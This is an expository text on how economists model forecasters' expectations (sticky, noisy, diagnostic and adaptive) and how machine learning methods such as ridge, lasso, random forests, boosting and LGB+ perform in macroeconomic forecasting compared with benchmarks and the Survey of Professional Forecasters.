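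In models of noisy information, everyone updates every period, but from an imperfect private signal:

new forecast = G × signal + (1 − G) × old forecast.

Forecasters rationally choose the weight G to give new information, much as in Muth's problem of separating trend from noise. Averaging across forecasters cancels out the noise, but the average forecast still adjusts only partly to news, and the slope is now β = (1 − G)/G. The same estimate of 1.23 therefore gives G = 0.45. All forecasters give their old forecast 55 percent of the weight, whereas in the previous model 55 percent of forecasters ignored the news.

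Fully informed forecasters could produce the same slope as those with outdated information if they dislike revising their forecasts, perhaps because they want to seem consistent to clients. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show this with a forecaster who minimizes the expected squared error plus α times the squared revision. The best forecast satisfies R − F = α(F − F₋₁), so β equals α.

Other evidence helps to separate these explanations. Under sticky information, people who update their forecasts update all of them at once, so β should be the same for every variable, but Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that it varies. Under noisy information, β should differ because some variables are noisier or less persistent than others. These two features accounted for about 20 to 30 percent of the variation in β in their data from 12 countries. They also cite a study in which European professionals changed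 about 75 percent of their forecasts each quarter. If 55 percent of forecasters had learned nothing new, far more forecasts should have stayed the same.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko also tested whether other information still predicted inflation errors after controlling for forecast revisions. Past inflation, interest rates and oil prices no longer did, as both information models imply. This counts against a plain adaptive rule, because forecasters who looked only at past inflation would have missed some of the information in interest rates and oil prices. Unemployment still predicted the errors, however, which is hard to reconcile with any of these explanations.

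### Diagnostic expectations

Under sticky or noisy information, each forecaster makes the best use of what she has seen. Her own revisions therefore can't predict her errors, and the negative individual coefficients that Bordalo and colleagues found need another explanation. Theirs is diagnostic expectations, in which people exaggerate whatever the latest news has made more likely. If Eₜ is the rational forecast now and Eₜ₋₁ the rational forecast of the same outcome one period ago, then

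diagnostic forecast = Eₜ + θ(Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁).

When θ = 0, the forecast is rational. When θ = 0.5, people react to news one and a half times as strongly as they should.

The formula assumes that outcomes come to mind more easily when news has made them more likely. Suppose news raises the true probability of a boom from 20 to 40 percent. The formula multiplies each outcome's new probability by (new/old)^θ and rescales the results to total 100 percent. With θ = 0.5, people put the chance of a boom at 52 percent. They overestimate it because a boom has become more likely than it was, even though no boom is still the likelier outcome.

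*On FIRE, news, and expectations* (Born, Enders and Müller, 2023) gives an example that fits the formula. A forecaster who expected no growth hears a report that GDP will rise by 2 percent. The report has a 50 percent chance of being right, and if it is wrong, GDP won't change. The rational forecast is 1 percent, and the diagnostic forecast, with θ = 0.5, is 1.5 percent. The diagnostic forecaster raises her forecast by 1.5 points and is half a point too high on average, so her individual coefficient is −1/3. If no news arrives next period, the exaggeration disappears and her forecast falls to 1 percent.

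The consensus forecast can still underreact, because false reports differ from person to person and cancel out. If everyone hears the report when it is true, the consensus is 1.5 percent, but GDP rises by 2 percent. If θ were above 1, the consensus in this example would overreact too.

Diagnostic expectations do not easily explain why individuals underreact in forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates. Born and colleagues also report their earlier study of about 3,000 German firms' forecasts of their own production. The firms generally overreacted to news about themselves but underreacted to news about the whole economy. Among the firms with a statistically significant response to economy-wide news, 92 percent underreacted. A single positive θ can't produce both results, and neither can typing errors, which only create apparent overreaction. The firms may have paid more attention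 to their own order books than to news about the economy.

### The adaptive rule with noisy signals

Liao went back to the adaptive rule and gave each forecaster a noisy private signal. The outcome yₜ follows an autoregression with persistence ρ, so a share ρ of any gap from the average remains one quarter later. Forecaster i sees yₜ plus private noise and applies a fixed γ:

forecastᵢ,ₜ = γ × signalᵢ,ₜ + (1 − γ) × forecastᵢ,ₜ₋₁.

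This looks like the noisy-information formula, but forecasters don't choose γ to suit the variable. They also forecast the same value for every horizon, because the rule doesn't account for shocks fading.

For a forecast h quarters ahead, the model implies these coefficients:

- Consensus errors on consensus revisions: ρʰ(1/γ − 1/2) − 1/2.
- Consensus errors on the latest outcome: ρʰ − γ/[1 − (1 − γ)ρ].
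- Individual errors on individual revisions: [ρʰ(2/γ − 1) − 1 − κn]/(2 + 2κn), where n is the variance of the private noise divided by that of the shocks, and κ = [1 − ρ(1 − γ)](1 + ρ).

The table shows an invented case with ρ = 0.9, γ = 0.5, n = 2 and h = 3, next to Liao's estimates from the SPF, with standard errors in brackets.

| Coefficient | Invented case | Consumer prices, 1981–2024 | GDP price index, 1968–2024 |
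| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus, on revisions | 0.59 | 0.72 (0.36) | 1.07 (0.34) |
| Consensus, on latest outcome | −0.18 | −0.05 (0.12) | 0.12 (0.07) |
| Individuals, on own revisions | −0.15 | −0.13 (0.10) | −0.14 (0.08) |

The model also reproduces a fourth pattern, in which forecasts react too little at first and too much later. In the invented case, a shock of 1 point leaves the outcome 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 points above average in the next four quarters. The consensus forecasts for those quarters are 0.5, 0.7, 0.76 and 0.74. The errors are +0.4 and +0.11 in the first two quarters, then turn negative. The model produces this pattern whenever γ is below ρ.

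As in the surveys, the early errors show up as underreaction to revisions and the later ones as overreaction to the latest outcome. With ρ = 0.9 and forecasts three quarters ahead, any γ between 0.21 and 0.84 produces all three consensus patterns. The individual coefficient is negative because the fixed rule doesn't allow for how noisy each forecaster's signals are, so a forecaster who gets a signal that is too high raises her forecast too far. This can happen without overreaction in the psychological sense.

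Liao tested the model by calculating γ twice, once from the measured coefficient on revisions and once from the coefficient on the latest outcome. If the model is right, the two values should agree. They were compatible, given the uncertainty, for consumer prices (0.52 and 0.33) but not for the GDP price index (0.47 and 0.05). With γ = 0.47, the model still matched the individual coefficient for GDP prices and came reasonably close to the path of forecasts after a shock.

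The better result for consumer prices is partly due to imprecision. The estimate of 0.33 has a standard error of 0.32, so it is compatible with almost any γ between 0 and 0.95. In the data for 1981–2007, no γ could produce the measured coefficient on the latest consumer price inflation.

Liao also estimated γ directly from how far the consensus moved after each surprise, and got only 0.15 for consumer prices in the full period. With the estimated persistence of 0.95, the formula then gives a coefficient on revisions of about 4.8 instead of 0.72. Liao treats the direct estimate as a check on the order of magnitude and accepts that no rule this simple can fully describe how people forecast. Even so, a gap that large suggests professionals use information the rule leaves out.

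### Does persistence make forecasters slower?

The adaptive and noisy-information models make opposite predictions about how the persistence of shocks affects the coefficient on revisions. Under the adaptive rule, γ stays the same however long shocks last, so forecasters miss more of a lasting shock than of a brief one. With γ = 0.5 and forecasts three quarters ahead, the coefficient rises from −0.31 to 0.59 as ρ goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

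Rational forecasters with noisy signals put more weight on new signals when shocks last longer, because old uncertainty about the variable carries over into the present. If the noise has twice the variance of the shocks, their coefficient falls from about 1.7 to 1.1 over the same range of ρ.

Liao estimated the coefficient and the persistence of inflation over rolling 20-year windows. Underreaction was stronger in windows where inflation was more persistent, for both price indexes, as the adaptive model predicts. But the coefficient and persistence both drift over time, and drifting series can seem related by chance. When Liao compared changes from one window to the next, the relationship remained clear for GDP prices (10.66, standard error 3.92) but not for consumer prices (2.98, standard error 3.52).

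This evidence is weaker than the number of windows for GDP prices, 139, might suggest, because the windows overlap and 56 years contain fewer than three separate 20-year periods. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's comparison across countries and variables favored noisy information. Both findings could be true if forecasters know that some variables are more persistent than others but are slow to notice when the persistence of one variable changes. That would be a form of learning, though neither study tests this explanation.

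The next table shows how far the two most common survey regressions can separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Consensus errors on revisions | Individual errors on own revisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sticky information | Positive, equal for all variables | Zero |
| Noisy information | Positive, smaller if shocks last longer | Zero |
| Reluctance to revise | Positive | Positive |
| Diagnostic, with noisy signals | Positive unless θ is large | Negative |
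| Adaptive, with noisy signals | Positive if γ is low, larger if shocks last longer | Negative if signals are noisy enough |

A positive consensus coefficient fits every row of the table. A negative individual coefficient fits only the last two rows, unless data errors caused it. The individual coefficient for unemployment is positive, which either an adaptive rule with little noise or reluctance to revise would explain.

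### Forecasts in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the researcher knows the process that generates the data and can show all participants the same observations. If participants underreact, it can't be because they missed the news, so their errors must come from how they use what they see.

In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) ran a large randomized experiment in which people forecast series generated by stable random processes. Participants overreacted to the latest observation, more so when the series was less persistent and when they forecast further ahead.

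Suppose the latest value of a series is 10 above average. If the series is pure noise, the best forecast is the average, and any response to the latest value is an overreaction. If nine tenths of a gap remains each period, the best forecast is 9 above average for the next period and 7.3 above average for three periods ahead. Diagnostic expectations don't explain why overreaction is strongest when persistence is low, because diagnostic forecasters exaggerate news, and the latest value of a pure-noise series contains no news about the next one.

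A fixed adaptive rule predicts the direction of both results correctly. With γ = 0.5, Liao's formula implies that people put 0.5 too much weight on the latest value of a pure-noise series, but only 0.01 too much when ρ = 0.9. For forecasts three periods ahead, the excess at ρ = 0.9 grows to 0.18, because the rule doesn't let the shock fade. The sizes are harder to match. Afrouzi and colleagues found that commonly used models don't easily account for how overreaction varies across settings, but their own model, in which people make imperfect use of past information, fits closely.

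An earlier experiment makes it less likely that participants merely needed more practice. In *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation*, Landier, Ma and Thesmar (2018) also asked people to forecast a simple, stable process and found little evidence of learning. People both stuck to old forecasts and extrapolated from recent values, but the tendency to extrapolate was much stronger.

In these experiments the forecasts don't affect the series. In markets they often do, and Cars Hommes and his co-authors built experiments with this feedback. In one that Peter Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues published in 2009, groups of six people forecast a price for 50 rounds. Before a small random shock was added, the price was about 0.95 times as far from 60 as the group's average forecast. With negative feedback, as in the farmers' cobweb, the price was on the opposite side of 60 from the average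 forecast. With positive feedback it was on the same side, as in a stock market, where people buy because they expect prices to rise.

The rational forecast is 60 in both markets. With negative feedback, prices settled near 60 within a few rounds. With positive feedback, participants soon agreed with one another, but often on the wrong price, and the market drifted or swung slowly around 60.

Under the adaptive rule, the speed of learning depends heavily on the sign of the feedback. If everyone first forecasts 50 and uses γ = 0.5, negative feedback produces a price of 69.5. The error is 19.5 points, but it moves the next forecast to 59.8, close to the equilibrium of 60. With positive feedback, the price is 50.5, so the error is only half a point and the next forecast is 50.2. The group then needs about 29 rounds to close half the distance to 60. Learning is slow because the shared forecast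 nearly comes true, which gives people little indication that they are badly wrong about the equilibrium.

### Households that switch rules

Hommes's experiments also showed that participants differ a lot. Eusepi and Preston report that the model that best describes the participants' forecasts is one in which people switch between forecasting rules according to the rules' recent performance. Branch tested this idea on households in *The Theory of Rationally Heterogeneous Expectations* (2004), using 129,950 answers to the Michigan survey from November 1977 to December 1993.

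Branch assumed that each household uses one of three rules and then adds a random personal error:

- Naive: the latest month's inflation, at an annual rate, will continue for a year.
- Adaptive: the rule with γ = 0.216, the value that gave the lowest mean squared error.
- Statistical: a set of equations that predicts inflation from past inflation, unemployment, money growth and the three-month Treasury bill rate.

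The share of households using rule j is proportional to exp[−b(MSEⱼ + Cⱼ)], where MSEⱼ measures the rule's recent errors and Cⱼ is a fixed cost of using it. If b is zero, accuracy has no effect. The larger b is, the faster households abandon a rule that has done badly.

Assuming that the share of households using each rule was fixed, Branch estimated that about 48 percent used the statistical rule, 45 percent the adaptive one and 7 percent the naive one. A model that let households switch rules fitted their answers significantly better, and rules lost users after large errors. But the switching was modest, as the share using the statistical rule averaged 52 percent and typically stayed within about 4 percentage points of that. The estimated "cost" was lowest for the statistical rule, which is the hardest to use, so Branch reinterpreted the cost as a predisposition to stay with certain methods.

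It is doubtful that half of all households were using anything like a set of statistical equations. The random personal error in the model has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so it is very hard to tell which rule produced a given answer. The statistical and adaptive rules also give similar forecasts much of the time. When Branch replaced the statistical rule with truly rational expectations, represented by actual future inflation plus noise, the estimated shares changed to 11 percent rational and 89 percent adaptive. Even the 11 percent may be too high, because the noise in that group's answers had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The group may have consisted largely of people who gave extreme answers that neither of the other rules could explain.

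## Machine learning applied to official statistics

FRED-MD, a standard research dataset, contains about 130 monthly US series on output, jobs, prices, credit and interest rates. Most go back to around 1960, so each has fewer than 800 observations, and a quarterly series such as GDP has a third as many. An ordinary regression with one coefficient per series can easily fit chance patterns. Machine learning methods limit how closely a model can fit the past, and some of them also let the effect of one series depend on the level of another.

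### What useless predictors cost

Suppose an economist believes that an outcome y depends on k predictors,

y = b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k + noise,

and estimates the coefficients by ordinary regression from n past observations. The noise has variance σ². If the predictors are in fact useless, every true coefficient is zero, and forecasting zero each time would give a mean squared error (MSE) of σ². The regression does worse, and three steps show by how much.

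1. The error on a new observation has two parts, the new noise and the effect of mistakes in the estimated coefficients. The two are unrelated, so their variances add up.
2. Let X be the table of past predictor values and x the new values. Given these, the second part has variance σ²x′(X′X)⁻¹x.
3. If the predictors follow a normal distribution, x′(X′X)⁻¹x averages k/(n − k − 1).

The MSE on new data is therefore σ²[1 + k/(n − k − 1)]. On the data used for estimation, it is only σ²(1 − k/n), because the coefficients are partly fitted to the noise in that data. The table shows both values for 200 observations, with σ² = 1.

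| Useless predictors | MSE on past data | MSE on new data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| 150 | 0.25 | 4.06 |
| 190 | 0.05 | 22.1 |

With 100 useless predictors, the regression seems to have halved the squared error when it has really doubled it.

The formula assumes that the observations are independent, that the noise has constant variance and is unrelated to the predictors, and that the relationship stays the same in the new period. It also assumes that the predictors average zero, so the regression needs no constant. Correlation among the predictors doesn't matter as long as it is the same in the new data. Economic data break several of these assumptions, mostly for the worse. For example, unemployment is usually close to its level in the previous quarter, so 200 quarters tend to contain less information than 200 independent observations.

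The same factor applies to useful predictors, but they also reduce σ². With 100 predictors and 200 observations, the predictors must explain just over half the variance of the outcome for the regression to beat a forecast that ignores them, which is difficult a year ahead.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, show overfitting on real data. They used 130 predictors to forecast next month's change in US unemployment with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple equations, each feeding the next. They varied how tightly they restricted the network and compared its forecasts with a benchmark, a constant forecast based on past changes. From 2000 to 2024, the unrestricted network's average absolute error was 50 percent larger than the benchmark's. With the restriction that had worked best from 1980 to 1999, the network's error was 5 percent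 smaller than the benchmark's, a gain that could easily be luck.

The predictors were more informative about bad outcomes. Chi and colleagues also forecast a worst case, the rise in unemployment that the actual change should exceed in only one month out of twenty. On a score designed for such forecasts, the restricted network's loss was 17 percent lower than the benchmark's, while the unrestricted network's was 30 percent higher. The test does not account for data revisions and publication delays, so a forecaster at the time would probably have gained less.

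### Factors, ridge and lasso

Many economic series rise and fall together over the business cycle, so a few averages can stand in for most of them. Suppose each of 100 series is the sum of a shared component and independent noise, and the noise has the same variance in every series. Averaging the 100 series keeps the shared component and cuts the noise variance to one hundredth of its level in a single series.

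A factor model generalizes this. It treats each series as a multiple of a few shared factors plus its own noise, and then forecasts from the factors. With one factor F, a forecast h periods ahead comes from

xᵢ,ₜ = λᵢFₜ + uᵢ,ₜ and yₜ₊ₕ = a + ρyₜ + βFₜ + error.

Economists usually estimate the factors by principal components. The first factor is the weighted sum of the series that accounts for as much of their total variance as possible, the second does the same for the variance that remains, and so on. A forecast based on four factors requires four coefficients. By the formula above, estimating them from 200 observations adds about 2 percent to the squared error, compared with 101 percent for 100 separate predictors.

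This method's weakness is that it chooses the factors without using the target. Building permits predict housing starts almost mechanically, because builders need a permit before they start. But permits are only one of 130 series, so they hardly affect the factors.

Ridge regression and lasso keep all the series but penalize large coefficients. Ridge chooses the coefficients that minimize

Σ(y − b₁x₁ − … − b_k x_k)² + λ(b₁² + … + b_k²),

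and lasso those that minimize

Σ(y − b₁x₁ − … − b_k x_k)² + λ(|b₁| + … + |b_k|).

If λ is zero, both are ordinary regression. As λ grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero and the forecast approaches a constant.

When the predictors are uncorrelated and the squared values of each add up to 1, ridge divides every ordinary regression coefficient by 1 + λ, while lasso moves each one towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero. If λ = 1 and ordinary regression gives coefficients of 2 and 0.4, ridge gives 1 and 0.2, and lasso gives 1.5 and 0. Ridge suits a target that many series each help to predict a little, but it shrinks the coefficient of a strong predictor by the same proportion as that of a useless one. Lasso suits a target with a few strong predictors, and Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, point out that the statistical case for it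 depends on most coefficients being zero or close to zero.

Lasso also has trouble with series that move together. Suppose two series are nearly identical and their coefficients should add up to 1. Ridge's penalty is λ if one series gets the whole weight but only λ/2 if they share it equally, so ridge splits it. Lasso's penalty is λ either way, so chance variation in the data determines which series it keeps. Chi and colleagues describe earlier research in which lasso forecast about as well as ridge, but the set of predictors it selected was unstable. The series that lasso selects are therefore a poor guide to what drives the economy.

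Choosing λ by how well the model fits the past data would bring the overfitting back, so researchers usually choose it by cross-validation. They divide the past data into, say, five blocks. For each candidate λ, they fit the model on four blocks and measure its errors on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested it on every block. They then use the λ with the lowest average error.

### Trees, forests and boosting

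Factor models, ridge and lasso all assume linear effects. If a 1-point rise in mortgage rates reduces construction by 2 percent in one of these models, a 5-point rise reduces it by 10 percent, whatever else is happening.

A regression tree doesn't make this assumption. It sorts past periods into groups using yes-or-no questions and forecasts the average outcome of the group that the current period falls into. In a tree for unemployment, the first question might be whether the rate rose by more than 0.3 points last quarter. If it didn't, the forecast is a small fall. If it did, the next question is whether banks are tightening their lending, and the forecast is a large rise if they are and a small one if they aren't. A computer finds each question by trying all the series and cut-offs and keeping the split that reduces the squared error most.

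A single tree is unstable, since a few unusual quarters can change its first question and everything below it. A random forest therefore averages the forecasts of many trees, often 500, each fitted to a different random sample of the past data. If each tree's forecast has variance v and any two have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/B].

If each tree's prediction has variance v and the correlation between any two trees is ρ = 0.4, the average of 500 trees has a variance of about 0.4v. Adding more trees hardly lowers this variance. A random forest lowers it by allowing each split to use only a random subset of the series, which makes the trees less alike.

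Because a random forest's forecast is an average of past outcomes, it can't exceed the highest outcome in its training data. This caused large errors in forecasts of Uzbekistan's GDP, which grew fast in 2024 and 2025 and rose above every earlier level. Abdurakhmonov (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Machine Learning Methods*, found that transforming GDP to remove its upward trend largely solved the problem.

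Trees are also inefficient at approximating straight lines. Suppose an outcome rises evenly from 0 to 8 as a predictor increases. A tree with four equal groups forecasts 1, 3, 5 and 7, so it can be wrong by up to one point even without noise. It has to estimate four averages, each from a quarter of the data, while a linear regression estimates two numbers from all of it. In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe (2026) calls it a familiar scene when a forest with a large panel of predictors forecasts much less accurately than an autoregression on four past values.

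Boosting adds small trees one after another:

1. Start with the average outcome as the forecast for every past period.
2. Calculate the errors and fit a small tree to them.
3. Add a fixed share of that tree's predictions to the forecasts, for example 10 percent.
4. Repeat, often hundreds of times, and stop when the errors on held-back data no longer fall.

Suppose the forecast for a past quarter is 5 and the outcome was 9. If the small tree predicts an error of 3 for quarters of this kind and the fixed share is a tenth, the forecast moves to 5.3. The procedure resembles the adaptive rule, with the fixed share in place of γ, but it repeatedly corrects forecasts of the same past periods instead of waiting for new outcomes. Boosting can pick up finer patterns than a forest, but it starts fitting noise if it runs for too long. Its forecasts are still made of steps, so it still has difficulty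 fitting straight lines and predicting new extremes.

Kernel ridge regression produces smooth curves without trees. It forecasts from past periods in which conditions resembled today's. The resemblance between two periods is exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance between their conditions and s is chosen by cross-validation. If s is too small, the model relies on one or two close matches, and if s is too large, the model treats all periods alike.

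### Early evidence that flexible models help

Until fairly recently, economists had found little benefit from including nonlinear relationships in macroeconomic forecasts. *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021) helped to change that view. In its tests on US inflation, machine learning models with many predictors were consistently more accurate than the standard benchmarks, and random forests were the most accurate of all. The paper attributes the forests' accuracy partly to how they select variables and partly to possible nonlinear links between inflation and other series.

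*The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning* (Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva, 2024) reproduced the main results, then added more methods, data for Canada and the United Kingdom, and US data up to October 2022. Random forests still did well, but other methods were often more accurate.

In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) compared models that differed in a single feature, to isolate what makes one forecast better than another. For example, they used the same factors in a linear equation and in a random forest. They forecast five US variables up to two years ahead, for 1980 to 2017, from 134 monthly series.

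Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that allowing for nonlinear effects improved forecasts most, with gains of up to 23 percent of the outcome's variance. No form of shrinkage did better on average than the old factor model, and methods that keep only a few predictors sometimes did much worse. Five-block cross-validation was generally at least as good as testing on only the most recent 25 percent of the past data, and the latter did badly in recessions. They recommend putting a few factors into a flexible model.

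The gains from nonlinearity were larger at longer horizons, and also when economic uncertainty was high, credit was tight or a housing bubble was bursting. On average, though, they were larger in expansions than in recessions. In a parallel test on Canadian data, nonlinearity helped less.

More data helped too, but less consistently. Adding other series helped inflation forecasts more at longer horizons. But at 3, 9 and 12 months, the most accurate forecast came from a kernel ridge regression that used only past inflation, so the gain there came from the form of the equation, not from big data. For housing starts, adding other series made forecasts worse over the last 20 years of the test.

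Chi and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about nonlinearity. When they forced their neural network to be linear, its unemployment forecasts hardly changed, and some were slightly more accurate. The forecast horizon may explain part of the disagreement. They mainly tested forecasts one month ahead, where Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also found the smallest gains and where kernel ridge regression could make forecasts worse. Both groups conclude that a flexible model needs firm restrictions.

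### Boosting with straight lines

Goulet Coulombe's LGB+ is designed to capture both linear and nonlinear patterns in one model. It modifies boosting so that each step fits both a small tree and a straight line to the current errors. The line uses only the series most correlated with those errors from a random subset. The procedure then tests both on observations left out of that step and adds a share of whichever predicts them better. A simpler variant alternates between a block of trees and one straight line.

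In simulations with 250 observations, weak signals and a truly linear relationship, ordinary regression explained 32 percent of the variance in new data, LGB+ 27 percent, a random forest 25 percent and plain boosting 22 percent. LGB+ did better than ordinary regression when the relationship was strongly nonlinear. But these simulations used only six predictors, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would compare with hundreds.

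The test on real data is more demanding. It compares the models with the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) on six US variables. The training data begin in 1961. The first test period runs from mid-2007 to the end of 2019. The second starts in 2022 for GDP, unemployment and industrial production and in 2021 for the other three variables, and ends in early 2025. The table shows RMSEs of next-quarter forecasts relative to those of an autoregression on four past values. The first number in each cell is for the period before COVID and the second for the period after.

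| Next quarter | Random forest | Plain boosting | Kernel ridge | LGB+ | SPF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | 0.86 / 1.43 | 0.86 / 1.51 | 1.29 / 3.11 | 0.67 / 1.39 | 1.07 / 1.15 |
| GDP growth | 0.93 / 1.06 | 1.02 / 1.40 | 0.84 / 1.11 | 0.91 / 1.07 | 0.90 / 1.20 |
| Industrial production | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.01 / 1.28 | 1.06 / 1.36 | 1.01 / 0.97 | 1.21 / 0.89 |
| Housing starts | 1.02 / 0.91 | 1.08 / 0.95 | 1.06 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 1.02 / 0.84 |
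| Inflation | 0.96 / 1.18 | 1.06 / 1.58 | 1.03 / 0.94 | 0.90 / 1.03 | 0.86 / 1.59 |
| Term spread (change) | 0.96 / 0.98 | 1.06 / 1.21 | 1.07 / 0.90 | 1.06 / 0.80 | – |

(The term spread is the gap between ten-year and three-month US government interest rates.)

Before COVID, LGB+ forecast unemployment with an RMSE a third below the autoregression's. Most of the improvement came from the straight lines, especially those for past unemployment and for new claims for unemployment benefits, which people file before they are counted in the unemployment rate. Trees also helped, probably because unemployment rises fast in recessions and falls slowly afterwards. Plain boosting used the same series but could only approximate the lines with steps, and it scored 0.86.

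The score for LGB+ rose from 0.67 before COVID to 1.39 afterwards. Housing starts are the only variable in the table for which it beat the autoregression in both periods, by only 3 to 4 percent. The SPF didn't beat the autoregression in both periods for any variable at this horizon. For unemployment, the panelists did worse than the autoregression before COVID and worse still afterwards, but their score changed much less than the models' scores did. For inflation, their score went from the best in the table, 0.86, to the worst, 1.59, because the second period includes the surge of 2021 and 2022, which they did not foresee.

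Even the best of these results is uncertain. LGB+'s lead on unemployment before COVID is 1.86 standard errors, slightly short of the usual threshold of about 2. The second period contains only 13 quarters for unemployment and 17 for inflation, and neither LGB+ nor the panelists did significantly worse than the autoregression on either variable in that period. Averaging squared errors also gives a few quarters with large errors a lot of influence. Measured by average absolute error, the panelists beat the autoregression on unemployment before COVID by 5 percent.

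Timing could also affect the comparison with the SPF. The panelists reply around the middle of a quarter, so a model given complete figures for that quarter has more information than they had. Goulet Coulombe delays 37 slowly published series by a quarter so that the models don't use figures too early, but the data still include later revisions. Such details matter even more if the machine's forecast is used as a standard for judging people.

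### The recession that didn't come

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022, and several series weakened as they had before earlier recessions. Plain boosting predicted a jump in unemployment that never happened, and LGB+ predicted a smaller one. According to Goulet Coulombe, the SPF was the only forecaster in the comparison that didn't predict a recession.

To find out which series were responsible, Goulet Coulombe shuffled the values of one series at a time and recalculated the forecasts. Shuffling a useful series makes the errors larger. For industrial production after COVID, shuffling the output of nondurable materials or consumer spending on services made the errors smaller, so these series had been making the straight-line part of the forecast worse. Output of nondurable materials had usually fallen sharply before recessions, but after the pandemic's supply problems,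 a fall no longer pointed to recession in the same way.

More complicated equations wouldn't necessarily have helped. The training data contain only a handful of recessions, and none of them followed a pandemic. The SPF panelists could consider that supply chains were recovering and employers were still short of workers, even though no earlier episode showed how much weight to give these facts.

The same rate increases made housing easier to forecast. Construction did slow, and the alternating variant of LGB+ scored 0.83 for next-quarter housing starts. Its forecasts can be rewritten as weighted averages of past outcomes, showing which episodes it relied on. For September 2022 it gave the most weight to the preceding year and then to 1981, when mortgage rates were approaching 18 percent. It gave almost none to the housing crash of 2007 and 2008, which came from bad loans rather than high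 interest rates. So 1981 was a good precedent for housing, although high rates then also brought a deep recession, which did not happen in 2022.

### When the benchmark fails

A model's relative RMSE can improve because the benchmark got worse. Suppose an autoregression has an RMSE of 0.2 points and a model has 0.3, for a ratio of 1.5. If the autoregression's RMSE then rises to 0.6 and the model's to 0.45, the ratio falls to 0.75 even though the model has become less accurate.

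Goulet Coulombe warns that this affects unemployment and industrial production after COVID, because the autoregression itself broke down there. The ratios can still rank the models, but a low ratio doesn't mean that a forecast was good. The paper attributes this to a "small denominator", but the denominator is the benchmark's error, which is large when the benchmark fails. The 1.39 for LGB+ is therefore worse than it looks, because LGB+ lost to a forecast that was itself doing badly.

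The results for forecasts four quarters ahead show what a failing benchmark can do.

| Four quarters ahead | Random forest | Plain boosting | Kernel ridge | LGB+ | SPF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | 0.90 / 1.45 | 0.85 / 1.46 | 1.30 / 2.00 | 0.87 / 1.56 | 0.91 / 0.49 |
| GDP growth | 1.00 / 0.65 | 1.02 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.67 | 1.04 / 0.61 | 0.93 / 0.76 |
| Industrial production | 1.00 / 1.12 | 1.04 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.58 | 1.07 / 0.97 | 1.02 / 0.68 |
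| Housing starts | 1.00 / 1.13 | 1.03 / 1.44 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.05 / 1.27 | 1.04 / 1.15 |
| Inflation | 0.90 / 1.22 | 0.87 / 1.25 | 0.88 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 1.18 | 0.80 / 1.00 |
| Term spread (change) | 0.95 / 1.19 | 1.02 / 1.20 | 0.95 / 1.02 | 1.21 / 0.95 | – |

For GDP growth, all five forecasts were about as accurate as the autoregression before COVID and much more accurate afterwards. The change is much more likely to have come from the autoregression getting worse than from five very different forecasts all improving at once.

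At this horizon, random forests, plain boosting and LGB+ all cut the RMSE for unemployment and inflation by roughly 10 to 15 percent before COVID, but none of the three beat the autoregression for GDP, industrial production or housing starts. After COVID, their gains in unemployment and inflation disappeared. Kernel ridge regression kept its lead on inflation, but its unemployment forecasts were very poor in both periods, so it was not a safe choice. The SPF was more dependable a year ahead than a quarter ahead, and its year-ahead forecasts of unemployment and GDP growth beat the autoregression in both periods.

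### Gains at longer horizons, in the US and elsewhere

Studies of other countries also tend to find that machine learning helps more at longer horizons, at least for inflation. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) uses only past inflation and unemployment to forecast Canadian inflation. One month ahead, a traditional model based on past inflation was significantly more accurate than every machine learning model. Six and twelve months ahead, random forests and boosting had RMSEs about 30 to 75 percent lower than those of the traditional models. Such large gains need confirmation, because the sample covers only 172 months and one inflation surge, and no model was best in every part of it.

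Abdurakhmonov's study of Uzbekistan, by contrast, uses more than 170 series but has only 96 months of data for inflation and 56 quarters for GDP. It compares nine machine learning methods with three traditional ones. For inflation, the machine learning methods improved forecasts more at longer horizons. For GDP, a model that used only past GDP was the most accurate at most horizons, though ridge, lasso and factor-type methods came close at short ones. The difference between the inflation and GDP results may be partly due to sample size, since 56 quarters are very few for a flexible method.

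The period studied matters at least as much as the forecast horizon, though its effect differs between models. LGB+ lost its lead on US inflation after 2020. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Gao, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) applied boosted trees to individual UK price records, and its forecasts beat one based on past inflation only after 2020. The records show how price changes are spread across products, which may be more informative after a large shock than in quiet years.

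In the United States, Montes-Galdón's neural network, which estimates trend inflation from 122 monthly series, predicted the surge in inflation earlier than professional forecasters did. At the start of 2021 it predicted inflation of close to 4 percent over the coming year, which was far too low but well above the SPF's forecast. Montes-Galdón attributes this early signal mainly to the series on employment and on money and credit. But the professionals predicted the fall in inflation sooner, and over the whole episode the network was only about as accurate as an ordinary autoregression.

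A forecaster has to choose a model before knowing which kind of period is coming. *Inflation in Croatia* (2026) tested ten models and found no consistent winner either, although its two best, one traditional and one based on boosting, were more accurate than the European Commission's projections. Forecasters can avoid choosing a single model by averaging the forecasts of several. In Abdurakhmonov's tests, the simple average of all nine machine learning forecasts had the lowest error for Uzbek inflation at nearly every horizon.

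## Machine forecasts as a test of human rationality

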